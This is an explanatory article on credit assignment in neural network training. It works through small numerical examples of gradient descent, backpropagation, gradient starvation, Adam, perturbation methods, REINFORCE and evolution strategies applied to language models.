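# How credit assignment determines what changes during training

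## What does credit assignment decide?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each adjustable part of a system contributed to the overall result, so that learning can change the right parts. In an artificial neural network, the parts are numbers, often billions of them, that set the strength of the connections between simple units. In a brain, they are synapses. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for what it does, credit can also go to individual actions. Every learning algorithm assigns credit in some way, because it has to change particular parts by particular amounts. Those choices determine what the system retains from an experience and what else changes as a side effect.

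Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, gave the classic statement of the problem in his 1961 essay *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. A game of chess ends with a clear result, but "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions", as *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) quotes him. The problem is to work out which of those decisions should change. Minsky considered the simplest scheme, which splits the credit equally, so that if a million decisions led to a win, each gets a millionth of it. He thought this could work in machines whose connections were sufficiently independent, but that such machines were correspondingly weak at solving problems.

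Minsky's cautionary example was a program by Friedberg that tried to learn to write programs. It generated 64 random instructions for a very simple simulated computer, ran them, and after each success raised the chance that the same instructions would appear in the same places again. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Part of the problem was that it changed one instruction at a time, so each step was very small. Minsky attributed the rest to credit assignment. A single instruction does nothing useful alone, so the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions, such as subroutines, and Friedberg's scheme couldn't assign credit to groups.

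### The vocabulary of training

A parameter is an adjustable number that the system stores. In a neural network most parameters are weights, each of which scales the signal on one connection. Parameters stay fixed while the network produces an answer and change only when it learns; Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*, describe these as a fast process and a slow one. The loss is a single number that measures how bad the output was. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. An update is the change that learning makes to the parameters, and the learning rate is a small number that scales it. The plainest way to combine these is gradient descent:

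new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient for that parameter

The smallest useful example has two weights, both starting at 0.5, and the output is y = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. The input is x = (2, 0), the target is 3, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1.

- The output is 0.5·2 + 0.5·0 = 1, so the error (output minus target) is −2 and the loss is 2.
- The gradient for each weight is the error times that weight's input. For w₁ this is −2·2 = −4, and for w₂ it is −2·0 = 0.
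- The update takes w₁ from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.1·(−4) = 0.9. The other weight stays at 0.5.
- The output on the same input is now 1.8 and the loss is 0.72.

Before the update, the two weights had the same value and were both used to compute the wrong output. Only w₁ changed, because the input to w₂ was zero, so changing w₂ could not have affected the output. This result applies only to this example. With the input (2, 1) and the same target, the error would have been −1.5 and both weights would have changed, w₁ to 0.8 and w₂ to 0.65.

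The credit signal (−4, 0) gives a direction and a size for each parameter. An update rule turns this signal into changes, and different rules can turn the same signal into different changes. Adam, an update rule widely used for large networks, divides a running average of past gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. On its first step, with the same learning rate, it would move w₁ by about 0.1, to 0.6, whatever the size of the gradient. Because Adam averages over past examples, on a later step it can also move w₂ even when the current example gives w₂ no credit. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, makes a similar distinction between computing an error, assigning credit and changing synapses. Adam is a fair example of the survey's caveat that the three are often entangled in practice.

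How good does a credit signal have to be? For the loss alone, not very. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, give the condition for an update ΔW to lower a loss L, provided the update is small:

(dL/dW)ᵀ ΔW < 0

In words: multiply each parameter's change by its gradient, add up the products, and the total must be negative. Following the gradient downhill guarantees this, since the total is then minus the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. In the example it comes to 0.4·(−4) + 0·0 = −1.6. (The real fall was 1.28, because the slope flattens as the output nears the target and the step was not tiny.)

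But many other updates would also lower the loss. A rule that moved w₁ to 0.9 and w₂ to 50 would lower the loss on this example by exactly as much, and would make the output badly wrong for nearly every input in which x₂ is not zero. So a falling loss is weak evidence that the rule assigned credit correctly.

### Parts of a system and steps in a sequence

If Minsky's chess player loses in forty moves, one problem is to find the move that lost the game, say the twenty-third. The other is to find what inside the program produced that move, perhaps a weight that puts too little value on the safety of the king. Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* gives the standard names for these problems. Temporal credit assignment divides the credit for the outcome of a sequence among the actions that came before it. Structural credit assignment divides the credit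 for an action among the component structures or internal decisions that could have produced it. Sutton's 1984 dissertation, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, was devoted to the temporal problem.

*Reinforcement Learning*, a page from the University of Wisconsin's computer science department, explains that a single reward at the end of a game reflects the success or failure of the entire system and doesn't single out any action or unit. Supervised learning removes the temporal problem of finding which action was responsible, because a teacher supplies the right answer after each output. The page adds that supervised learning also indicates the error of individual units, but the right answer does this directly only for the output units. Backpropagation calculates the errors of the earlier units using the chain rule.

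*Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) treats backpropagation as the model case of structural credit assignment, and temporal-difference learning, which compares successive predictions of future reward, as the model case of temporal credit assignment. The two kinds can overlap. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), which uses "spatial" for what others call structural, points out that backpropagation through time turns a temporal problem into a spatial one. This method treats each time step of a network as another layer, with the same weights in every layer, and assigns credit across the layers.

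The distinction between a parameter and a function matters just as much for what follows. A parameter is one number. A function is something the system can do, such as adding two digits or recognising a face. It usually depends on many parameters working together, and the same parameter may take part in many functions. Friedberg's program failed for this reason. Gradient descent does far better because it measures how each parameter matters given the current values of all the others, but it still changes individual numbers, and the gradient doesn't show which of them belong together.

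The function a model computes also doesn't determine which parameters get the credit. Take y = a·b·x, where x is the input and a and b are weights. The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 2, b = 0.5 both compute y = x. If the input is 1 and the target is 2, the error is −1 in both cases. At the first setting, each weight has a gradient of −1. At the second, the gradient is −0.5 for a and −2 for b, because a small change in a is multiplied by 0.5 and a small change in b is multiplied by 2. The two systems behave identically on every input, but the same training example would change their weights by different amounts, and after one update they would no longer behave identically.

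### Two meanings of "global" and "local"

Writers on learning often describe methods as global or local, but they use these terms for two different properties: whose objective the learning serves and how specific a signal each part receives.

Minsky's later book *The Society of Mind* uses "local" and "global" to describe whose goal an action must serve to be rewarded. In a section titled *Local Responsibility*, Alice owns a wholesale store and asks her manager, Bill, to increase sales. Bill tells the salesman, Charles, to sell more radios. Charles lands a large, profitable order, but the firm then learns that radios are in short supply and it cannot deliver them. Under a local scheme, Bill rewards Charles for doing what his supervisor asked, but under a global scheme Charles gets nothing because the sale did not help Alice.

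The forum essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* uses the words for the signal. It describes older learning systems that judged a whole set of rules together as global, and those that credited each small rule separately as local, and it concludes that backpropagation "turned global feedback into local, in a theoretically sound way". By Minsky's usage backpropagation is a global method, since every weight answers to one loss on the final output. By the essay's usage it delivers local credit. Both descriptions are right, and the confusion goes away once the two questions stand in separate columns:

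| Method | Whose objective? | How specific is the signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Global: one loss on the output of the whole system | A separate number for each parameter |
| Broadcast reward | Global: one reward for the whole system | The same number for every part |
| Layer-wise losses | Local: one loss for each layer | Usually a separate number for each parameter, computed from its own layer's loss |

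Al Mubasher and Awad make a similar distinction when they compare learning mechanisms, listing the source of the objective in one column and the scope of the update in another. Of the 32 pairings of network type and learning method in their survey, 16 rely on exact gradients of a global objective. They chose these pairings to be representative and warn that the counts do not measure how common each method is.

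Error signals vary in how specific they are. *Shunting Inhibition and Dendritic Branching Shape Local Credit Assignment* (2026), which models neurons with branching inputs, distinguishes the exact error for each compartment of a neuron from two approximations. The first is a vector of errors in which each coordinate goes to the matching neuron, and the second is a single number per example that goes to all neurons and compartments.

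A broadcast signal can produce different changes at different synapses. An earlier version of the model in *Unipolar Neuron Networks Trained by Recirculation for Reward-Based Continual Learning* (2026) sent one temporal-difference error to every synapse, and each synapse combined it with local quantities. In the two-weight example, if both weights receive the error of −2 and each multiplies it by its own input, the results are −4 and 0, the exact gradient. This match depends on the network having one layer and one output. In a deeper network, a weight's effect also depends on the weights that come after it, and a broadcast error carries no information about those. A broadcast reward carries even less information, because a bad score could mean the output was too high or too low.

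Layer-wise losses differ from backpropagation in the middle column of the table. In *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses* (2026), for instance, each layer of an image classifier has groups of channels assigned to the different classes, and the layer's loss is computed from how much activity falls within each group. The layer's weights follow the gradient of that loss and receive no error from later layers. How well a layer can learn this way is an empirical question, but a local objective need not work against the global one. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) searches for local losses whose combined updates satisfy a target global objective.

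That sort of design matters because, as Bredenberg and Savin note, if a brain is a collection of systems with partly different goals, improving on one objective can easily harm performance on the others. But Minsky held that global schemes learn more slowly, because an agent learns nothing unless an unbroken chain of accomplished subgoals connects its action to the top-level goal. His argument holds for all-or-nothing rewards but not for backpropagation, which computed a precise adjustment to w₁ from a wrong answer. The slowness that worried Minsky comes from a signal that carries little information, and a global objective can supply one that carries much more.

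(Neuroscientists have yet another use for "local", which concerns where the information comes from. Montanari and colleagues call an update rule local when it depends only on the activity of the two neurons that a synapse connects. A rule can be local in this sense and still serve a global objective.)

### Modules and interference

A module is a part of a system that performs an identifiable function and can be changed or removed with little effect on the rest. This is a working definition; the formal one depends on whether two learned functions stay independent after an update. A system made of modules still needs credit assignment. When Rothkopf and Ballard had a simulated agent learn several visuomotor skills as separate modules and use them in combination, the credit for the overall performance still had to be divided among the modules.

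Interference is a change in one learned behaviour caused by an update made for another. In the two-weight system, training on the input (2, 0) moved w₁ from 0.5 to 0.9. The output for (0, 2) stayed at 1 because it does not depend on w₁. The output for (2, 1) rose from 1.5 to 2.3, even though that input was not used in training. If 1.5 was correct, the update made that output wrong.

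## How does backpropagation determine how far each weight moves?

In the two-weight example, both weights fed the output directly, so each gradient was the error times the input. Most weights in a deep network are further from the output. Changing one changes the activity of a unit, which changes the units it feeds, and so on up to the output. The gradient has to include all these effects, and backpropagation is an efficient way to calculate it.

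### The rule for one weight

Take a network built in layers. Each unit j adds up the activities of the units below it, each multiplied by a weight, and then applies a fixed function φ to the total:

z_j = Σ_i w_ji · a_i

a_j = φ(z_j)

Here a_i is the activity of unit i, w_ji is the weight on the connection from i to j, and z_j is the total input to unit j. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

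The weight w_ji affects the loss only through z_j, so the chain rule splits its gradient into two factors. One is how fast z_j changes with the weight. This is simply a_i, because z_j contains the term w_ji · a_i. The other is how fast the loss changes with z_j, which we can write as δ_j and think of as the error at unit j. So:

gradient for w_ji = δ_j · a_i

In words, a weight's gradient is the activity entering it times the error returned to the unit it feeds.

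That leaves the errors. For an output unit, with half the squared error as the loss, δ is the output minus the target, times the slope of φ at that point. A hidden unit i reaches the loss through every unit j that it feeds, and the weight w_ji scales its effect on each of them. Its error is therefore

δ_i = φ′(z_i) · Σ_j w_ji · δ_j

where φ′ is the slope of φ. This formula gives the errors in one layer from the errors in the layer above it. The computer first runs the network forwards to get the activities, then starts at the output and works back one layer at a time. The same weight that carries activity up carries error down.

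Backpropagation computes each unit's error once and reuses it for every weight that feeds the unit, so computing all the gradients takes about as much computation as one forward pass, as Montanari and colleagues point out. The alternative of changing each weight slightly and rerunning the network to see how much the loss changed would take a billion extra runs per update for a network with a billion weights. Backpropagation does need more memory, because the computer has to keep the activities from the forward pass until the backward pass reaches them.

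Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method behind backpropagation in his 1970 master's thesis, and Paul Werbos applied it to neural networks in his 1974 dissertation. It spread after *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed that hidden units could learn useful features this way. One network in the paper learned facts about an English family and an Italian family whose trees had the same structure. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", it had to name the relative. After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 facts, it also got the other four right.

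Nobody had specified what the hidden units should represent. Of the six units that received the person's name, one came to distinguish English from Italian people, another encoded the person's generation, and another the branch of the family. Apart from the nationality unit, most of the six responded similarly to an English person and their Italian counterpart, so the network could use the same later weights for both. This sharing helped the network to generalise, but it also meant that an update made for one family could change the answers for the other.

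Rumelhart and colleagues started from small random weights because two hidden units with identical incoming and outgoing weights would get identical gradients under this rule. The two units' weights would then change by the same amounts and stay identical however long training lasted.

### A network with three paths

The smallest network that shows how credit depends on the other weights has one input, three hidden units and one output:

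y = Σ_i v_i · ReLU(w_i · x)

Suppose the input x is 1, the incoming weights are w = (1, 1, −1) and the outgoing weights are v = (1, 0.1, 1). The hidden activities are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.1. If the target is 2, the error is −0.9. The gradient for each w_i is the error times v_i times the input, if hidden unit i is active. The gradient for each v_i is the error times that unit's activity.

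| Path | Contribution to the output | Gradient for w | Gradient for v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.09 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two hidden units have the same incoming weight and the same activity, but w₁ gets ten times as much credit as w₂ because the outgoing weight v₁ is ten times as large as v₂. The third unit also has a large outgoing weight, but its input is negative. ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so a small change in w₃ doesn't change the output.

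This is exactly right for small changes, since nudging w₁ moves the output ten times as far as nudging w₂. But w₁ isn't necessarily the best weight to change. Raising w₃ from −1 to 0.9 would bring the output to exactly 2 without changing the other paths, but gradient descent can't find this solution from the current weights. The gradient depends only on what each weight does at its present value, so a path gets no credit for how useful it could be after a large change.

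The gradients for v make the split between the paths less uneven. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises v₂ from 0.1 to 0.19, which nearly doubles the share of the error that w₂ receives on the next step. Suppose training continues in very small steps until the loss is zero. The first path then contributes 1.63 to the output, the second 0.37 and the third still nothing, so the first path supplied 0.63 of the missing 0.9 and the second supplied 0.27. The second path gained this much because its incoming weight was already large. If both of its weights had started at 0.1, it would have ended up at only 0.02, and the first path at 1.98.

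So credit goes mostly to paths already in use, and the changes make those paths stronger. The same effect can occur in networks made of competing experts, where an expert with an early lead gets more training. But which paths are in use depends on the example. With the input x = −1, the third unit switches on and the other two switch off, so only the weights on the third path change. Training on x = 1 did not change the answer for x = −1.

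### Credit across many layers

The factor of 0.1 that shrank the credit for w₂ came from a single outgoing weight. In a deep network, backpropagation multiplies the returned error by weights and slopes at every layer. The logistic curve, a common choice for φ in early networks, never has a slope above 0.25. With one unit per layer and weights of 1, ten such layers reduce the error to less than a millionth of its original size. The last layers then learn while the first ones barely change, and at low numerical precision the smallest changes can be lost to rounding.

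The error shrinks as it passes back through layers that multiply it by factors below 1. Sepp Hochreiter identified this vanishing gradient problem in his 1991 thesis. Factors above 1 cause the opposite problem, exploding gradients. ReLU helps prevent vanishing gradients because its slope is 1 for every active unit. Residual connections help more because they add a layer's input to its output, which gives the error a route back that skips the multiplication.

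Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks with random weights scaled so that errors kept their length on average on the way back. Despite this scaling, the layers of very deep networks together greatly amplified errors in a few directions and almost erased them in most others. When the weights in each layer instead started as a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector, the time that linear networks took to learn handwritten digits no longer grew with depth.

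### Strong patterns first

Saxe and colleagues could find exact solutions to these problems because they studied deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no φ. Such a network can't compute anything a single layer couldn't, but it learns very differently because the credit for each layer still depends on the weights in the others.

Their method splits the training data into modes. A mode is a pattern across the inputs paired with a pattern across the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together in the data. In a network with one hidden layer, let a be the strength of the connection from the input pattern into the hidden layer, and b the strength from there to the output pattern. The network has learned the mode when a · b = s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the modes start out separate in the hidden layer, then

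rate of change of a = b · (s − a·b) / τ

rate of change of b = a · (s − a·b) / τ

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. As in the three-path network, each connection changes by the remaining error times the strength of the other connection.

When a and b both start near zero, each gets almost no credit because the other is small. The mode barely improves for a long time, then rises quickly, then levels off. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s. Suppose a · b starts at 0.001 for two modes, one of strength 2 and one of strength 1. The stronger mode is half learned at 1.9τ, when the weaker one has reached only 4% of its final value. The weaker mode is half learned at about 3.5τ.

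This difference comes entirely from the second layer. A network with a single layer of weights, starting from zero on the same data, would learn half of each mode in 0.69τ.

Saxe and colleagues tested the theory on 32 items, each with 1,000 features, which they generated from a branching tree so that closely related items shared more features. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves fairly closely, even though the exact solution requires modes that start out separate and theirs did not. A network with a curved activation function (tanh) behaved similarly, but they thought this probably depended on the problem. *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the theory of deep learning, describes how the same mathematics reproduces a pattern in which children learn broad distinctions between kinds of things before finer ones. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), a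 theory of how ReLU networks learn features, still uses this approach to calculate the training dynamics of linear networks and of modules formed from them.

In the exact solution, the network learns weak modes late but still learns them, because learning one mode doesn't reduce another's remaining error, s − a·b. The exception is a network with fewer hidden units than modes, which ends up keeping only the strongest ones.

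### When one feature removes the error for another

Features of real data often overlap. If two features help with the same examples, learning the first reduces the error that would have trained the second. This happened in the three-path network, where the output reached 2 mostly because of the first path, and the second path then stopped growing.

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a network for giving the right answer a low probability. With two classes, the error signal for an example is 1/(1 + e^score), where the score measures how strongly the network favours the right class. At a score of 0 the signal is 0.5. If one feature alone brings the score to 5, the signal falls to 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. Backpropagation multiplies every weight's gradient for that example by this signal, including the gradients of weights that could have learned something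 else from the example.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this effect. It analysed a case in which one feature was present in every example of a class and a second in only some of them, and found that the frequent feature slowed the learning of the rarer one. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, then gave a formal definition. Let s₁ be the strength of feature 1 in the training data and z₂ the trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

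dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

If feature 1 were stronger in the data, the trained network would respond less to feature 2, even though feature 2 had not changed. This has been proved for the case where the two features are slightly coupled and feature 1 is the stronger one. The proof covers classification into two classes by very wide networks, whose output changes almost linearly with their parameters.

In their simplest experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. The network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training, several standard regularisation methods and a different architecture didn't change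 this.

They proposed a remedy called spectral decoupling, which adds a penalty on large output scores in place of the usual penalty on large weights. In their theory this stops the learning of one feature from affecting the learning of another. With it, the network learned a curved boundary again. They also tested it on images:

- In the first test, the network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The researchers coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test, and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. A network trained on grey digits, which could use only shape, got 73.0%.
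- In the second test, the network had to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. With ordinary training, average accuracy was 94.6% but accuracy on the worst group was 40.4%. Spectral decoupling raised the worst-group figure to 83.2%, while the average fell to 91.6%.

The digit experiment is more revealing because the researchers also tested the networks on images with the digits removed, leaving only the misleading colour. Both the ordinary network and the one with spectral decoupling scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use colour. The second network had also learned shape, which was learnable from the same training images. Its colour-based predictions were less confident, so shape could outweigh colour.

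These results fit the starvation account well, but they are indirect evidence for it, because a penalty on large scores makes a network less confident in general, which could help for other reasons. The researchers also acknowledge that they used the test images to choose settings for every method in the digit experiment, and the hair experiment used a modified penalty with four settings to tune. The accuracies therefore reflect good tuning, and probably overstate what someone would get without knowing which feature was misleading.

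If the dominant feature is also reliable on new data, starving the weaker ones may protect the network from overfitting. Starvation is harmful when the dominant feature is a shortcut that fails on new data. Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a thought experiment in which a network learns from a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. Copying the arrows gives zero loss, which leaves no error from which to learn chess.

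### What the optimizer changes

Everything so far concerns the gradient, and plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to it. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, changes those proportions. With m and q for its running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, both corrected for having started at zero, the update is

change = − learning rate × m / (√q + ε)

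where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. On the first step m is the gradient and √q is its absolute value, which is why the size of the gradient hardly matters unless it is tiny. With a learning rate of 0.1, the incoming weights of the three-path network change as follows:

| Weight | Gradient | Change under gradient descent | Change on Adam's first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | −0.9 | +0.09 | +0.1 |
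| w₂ | −0.09 | +0.009 | +0.1 |
| w₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two weights no longer differ tenfold in how far they move, because Adam can enlarge a weak credit signal. The third weight still doesn't move, because its credit signal is zero, and zero divided by ε is zero.

On later steps, the change depends mainly on how consistent a weight's gradient is. With the default settings, a weight whose gradient is −0.09 at every step keeps moving by the full learning rate. If the gradient alternates between 0.9 and −0.9, the weight eventually moves back and forth by about 5% of the learning rate, because the positive and negative values nearly cancel in m. Kingma and Ba consider this desirable because a gradient that keeps changing sign is an unreliable guide to the right direction.

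Weights that rarely get credit can move by several times the learning rate when they do get it. Suppose thousands of examples with x = 1 have left w₃ with a gradient of zero, and then one example with x = −1 gives it credit. With default settings, Kingma and Ba's bound for this extreme case allows w₃ to move by up to about 3.2 times the learning rate in that step. Because m fades gradually, w₃ keeps moving in later steps even if its gradient is zero again, for a total of about 32 times the learning rate. These distances depend heavily on how quickly old values fade from q, the average of the squares. The default decay rate is 0.999, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists 0.95 as typical, and with that value the first move would be about 0.45 times the learning rate.

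Kingma and Ba tested Adam on rare inputs by training a classifier of film reviews whose inputs were the 10,000 most frequent words. Each review contains few of these words, so most weights get a gradient of zero from most reviews. AdaGrad, an earlier method designed for such data, beat gradient descent with momentum by a large margin, and Adam reduced the loss as fast as AdaGrad. On images of handwritten digits, Adam was about as fast as gradient descent with momentum. The experiments measured the loss, not the movement of individual weights, but this contrast is what one would expect if rescaling mainly helps weights that seldom get credit.

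However, Adam did not prevent gradient starvation when Pezeshki and colleagues tried it in their experiment with points in a plane. The network still ignored the vertical coordinate. A likely reason is that Adam rescales each weight's update separately, while a feature usually depends on many weights that other features also use. Making the update to a shared weight larger doesn't change which feature its gradient comes from.

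## What changes when every weight learns from the same score?

Backpropagation needs a way to trace how each weight affects the loss, and often there isn't one. The score may come from a game or a person's rating, and a brain or custom chip may have no route for sending errors backwards. The only feedback is then one number for the whole attempt. A learning algorithm can still use that number by varying the system at random and favouring the variations that go with better scores.

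Weight perturbation is the most direct way to do this. The algorithm measures the loss, adds a small random number to every weight, and measures the loss again. If the loss fell, it moves the weights in the direction of the random change. If the loss rose, it moves them the opposite way. Write ξ for the list of random numbers, one for each weight, drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ for a small number that scales them. The estimate of the gradient is

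(L(w + σξ) − L(w)) / σ · ξ ≈ (g·ξ) ξ

where g is the true gradient and g·ξ means multiplying each weight's gradient by its random number and adding up the products. The approximation holds when σ is small. The factor g·ξ is a single number, and every weight receives the same one. The weights get different changes only because each multiplies that number by its own noise.

Suppose the noise is (0.5, 1) in the first two-weight example, where the gradient was (−4, 0). Then g·ξ is −2 and the estimate is (−1, −2). With a learning rate of 0.1, w₁ goes from 0.5 to 0.6 and w₂ goes from 0.5 to 0.7. The weight that had no effect on the output moved twice as far as the one that did. If the noise had been (0.5, −1), w₂ would have moved down by the same amount. Over many draws, the changes to w₂ cancel and the changes to w₁ add up, but any single update changes both weights.

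### How much of one estimate is noise

The estimate for weight i is the sum over all weights j of g_j ξ_j ξ_i. The product ξ_j ξ_i averages 0 when i and j differ and 1 when they are the same, so the estimate averages to g_i, the gradient for weight i.

Its length is another matter. Split ξ into a part u along the gradient and a part at right angles to it, with squared length r². The squared length of the estimate is then |g|² u² (u² + r²). For Gaussian noise u² averages 1, u⁴ averages 3, and r² averages N − 1, where N is the number of weights. So

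expected squared length = |g|² (3 + N − 1) = (N + 2) |g|²

For a single weight, the expected squared change is |g|² + 2g_i², where |g| is the length of the entire true gradient and g_i is that weight's component of it. A weight with zero true gradient therefore still changes randomly, with an expected squared change of |g|². If a million weights have gradients of equal size, the noise in each weight's change is about a thousand times larger than the signal.

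The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is |u| divided by the length of ξ, or roughly 1/√N. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.) With a million weights, it is typically about 0.001. The cosine can't be negative, so a step against the estimate passes Bredenberg and Savin's test for lowering the loss. But the step has to be tiny, because it is nearly at right angles to the true gradient.

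Averaging K independent estimates leaves the signal alone and divides the squared noise by K:

expected squared length = |g|² (1 + (N + 1)/K)

For the estimated gradient to have a cosine of about 0.7 with the true gradient, the number of extra runs, K, has to be about as large as the number of weights, N. A model with a million weights would need about a million extra runs for one estimate that accurate, no fewer than changing the weights one at a time would take.

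### Adding noise to units or choices

Node perturbation adds the noise to the units instead of the weights. Each unit gets one random number, and each weight's estimated gradient is the change in loss times the noise of the unit it feeds, times the activity that entered through it. The two-weight example has one output unit. If its noise is 0.5, the loss changes at a rate of −2·0.5 = −1, which gives an estimated error of −1·0.5 = −0.5. Multiplying by the inputs (2, 0) gives (−1, 0). The irrelevant weight doesn't move, because its estimate is multiplied by its input, which was zero.

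Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, calculated exactly how much these choices matter in a single layer of linear units that learns to copy another network. With the best learning rate for each method, node perturbation was slower than gradient descent by a factor of the number of outputs, and weight perturbation was slower than node perturbation by a factor of the number of inputs. They checked this in simulations with 20 inputs and 25 outputs. By their formulas, reducing the error tenfold in that network takes roughly 50 examples with gradient descent, 1,400 with node perturbation and 25,000 with weight perturbation. Both perturbation methods also level off at a small error that depends on the size of the noise.

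However, when Werfel and colleagues gave gradient descent, node perturbation and weight perturbation the same very small learning rate, the learning curves were the same. The parts of a small step that are perpendicular to the gradient hardly affect the loss, and the parts along the gradient add up over many steps. The curves also matched in a network with two layers of tanh units. As they raised the learning rate, weight perturbation stopped working first, then node perturbation. So the noise mainly limits how fast a system can learn, though gradient descent learns much more slowly in an equal-rate comparison than it could at a higher rate. They also noted that their analysis was close to a worst case, because every direction mattered equally. If a problem effectively has fewer dimensions, the noise can slow learning less.

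REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, applies to any system that makes random choices and knows their probabilities. Its rule is

change in w = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × rate at which the log probability of the choice rises with w

The baseline is usually an estimate of the expected reward. Suppose one weight sets the probability of choosing A over B through the logistic curve, and both are equally likely. The reward is 10 for A and 9 for B. As the weight increases, the log probability of A changes at a rate of 0.5 and that of B at a rate of −0.5. Without a baseline, the credit signal is this rate times the reward, which is 5 for A and −4.5 for B. Their average, 0.25, is the true gradient of the expected reward, but each signal is about twenty times too large and B's has the opposite sign from the average. Subtracting a baseline of 9.5 from the reward makes both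 signals exactly 0.25. A baseline rarely removes all the noise as it does here, but it doesn't bias the average as long as it doesn't depend on the choice.

Werfel and colleagues derived their node perturbation rule from the REINFORCE framework by treating the noisy output as the choice. In a language model, the choice is the text it generates. Every weight receives the same reward, but backpropagation computes the last factor in the rule separately for each weight. PPO and GRPO, two widely used methods for training language models on rewards, build on this idea. Their noise comes from sampling words, so they don't have to explore the billions of directions in which the weights could move.

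### Evolution strategies with billions of weights

Evolution strategies (ES) do explore those directions. The modern version is weight perturbation with a population. In each iteration, the algorithm makes K copies (offspring) of the current model (the parent), adds different noise to each, and scores them all. It normalises each score by subtracting the population's mean and dividing by the standard deviation. It then multiplies each copy's noise by its normalised score and averages the results. The update is this average times a learning rate. The algorithm needs no backward pass, which saves a lot of memory.

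For a model with 7 billion parameters and a population of 30, the formula above gives a cosine of about 0.00007, so one would expect such a method to make no progress.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tried it anyway, on seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and with a population of 30. The task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. All methods used the same number of evaluations. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for five of the models:

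| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES came first on all seven models, even though the researchers tuned PPO and GRPO for each model and used a single setting for ES. But this is one narrow task, and the size of the lead doesn't seem to generalize. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared ES with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, again with a population of 30. On Countdown, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 75.1% after 100 iterations of ES, and to 74.5% with GRPO. ES was also ahead on mathematics and reading comprehension, but it needed 300 iterations to overtake GRPO on chemistry questions.

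Larger populations work too. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) gave the noise in each weight matrix a simple low-rank structure, so that a graphics processor could score many perturbed models at once. They trained recurrent language models from the RWKV-7 family. With the same hardware and time, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35% on Countdown, against 23% with GRPO. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 one, but only from 11% to 13% on another competition. They had no GRPO result at that size because GRPO with the Adam optimizer needed too much memory.

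### Where the noise goes

The variance calculation turns out to be right about the updates. Hoy and colleagues derived a formula for how far the weights should drift if ES does nothing but a random walk in directions that don't affect the score:

expected squared distance = α² · N · T / K

Here α is the learning rate and T is the number of iterations. With a learning rate of 0.00075, 4 billion parameters and a population of 30, this gives a distance of about 87 after 100 iterations and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.28 after training on one task and 173.00 after four in a row. Almost all of the movement was noise. GRPO, which reached similar accuracy, moved the weights by 1.00 and 1.84. After the first task, 88% of the weights had changed by no more than 0.00001 with GRPO, compared with 3.8% with ES.

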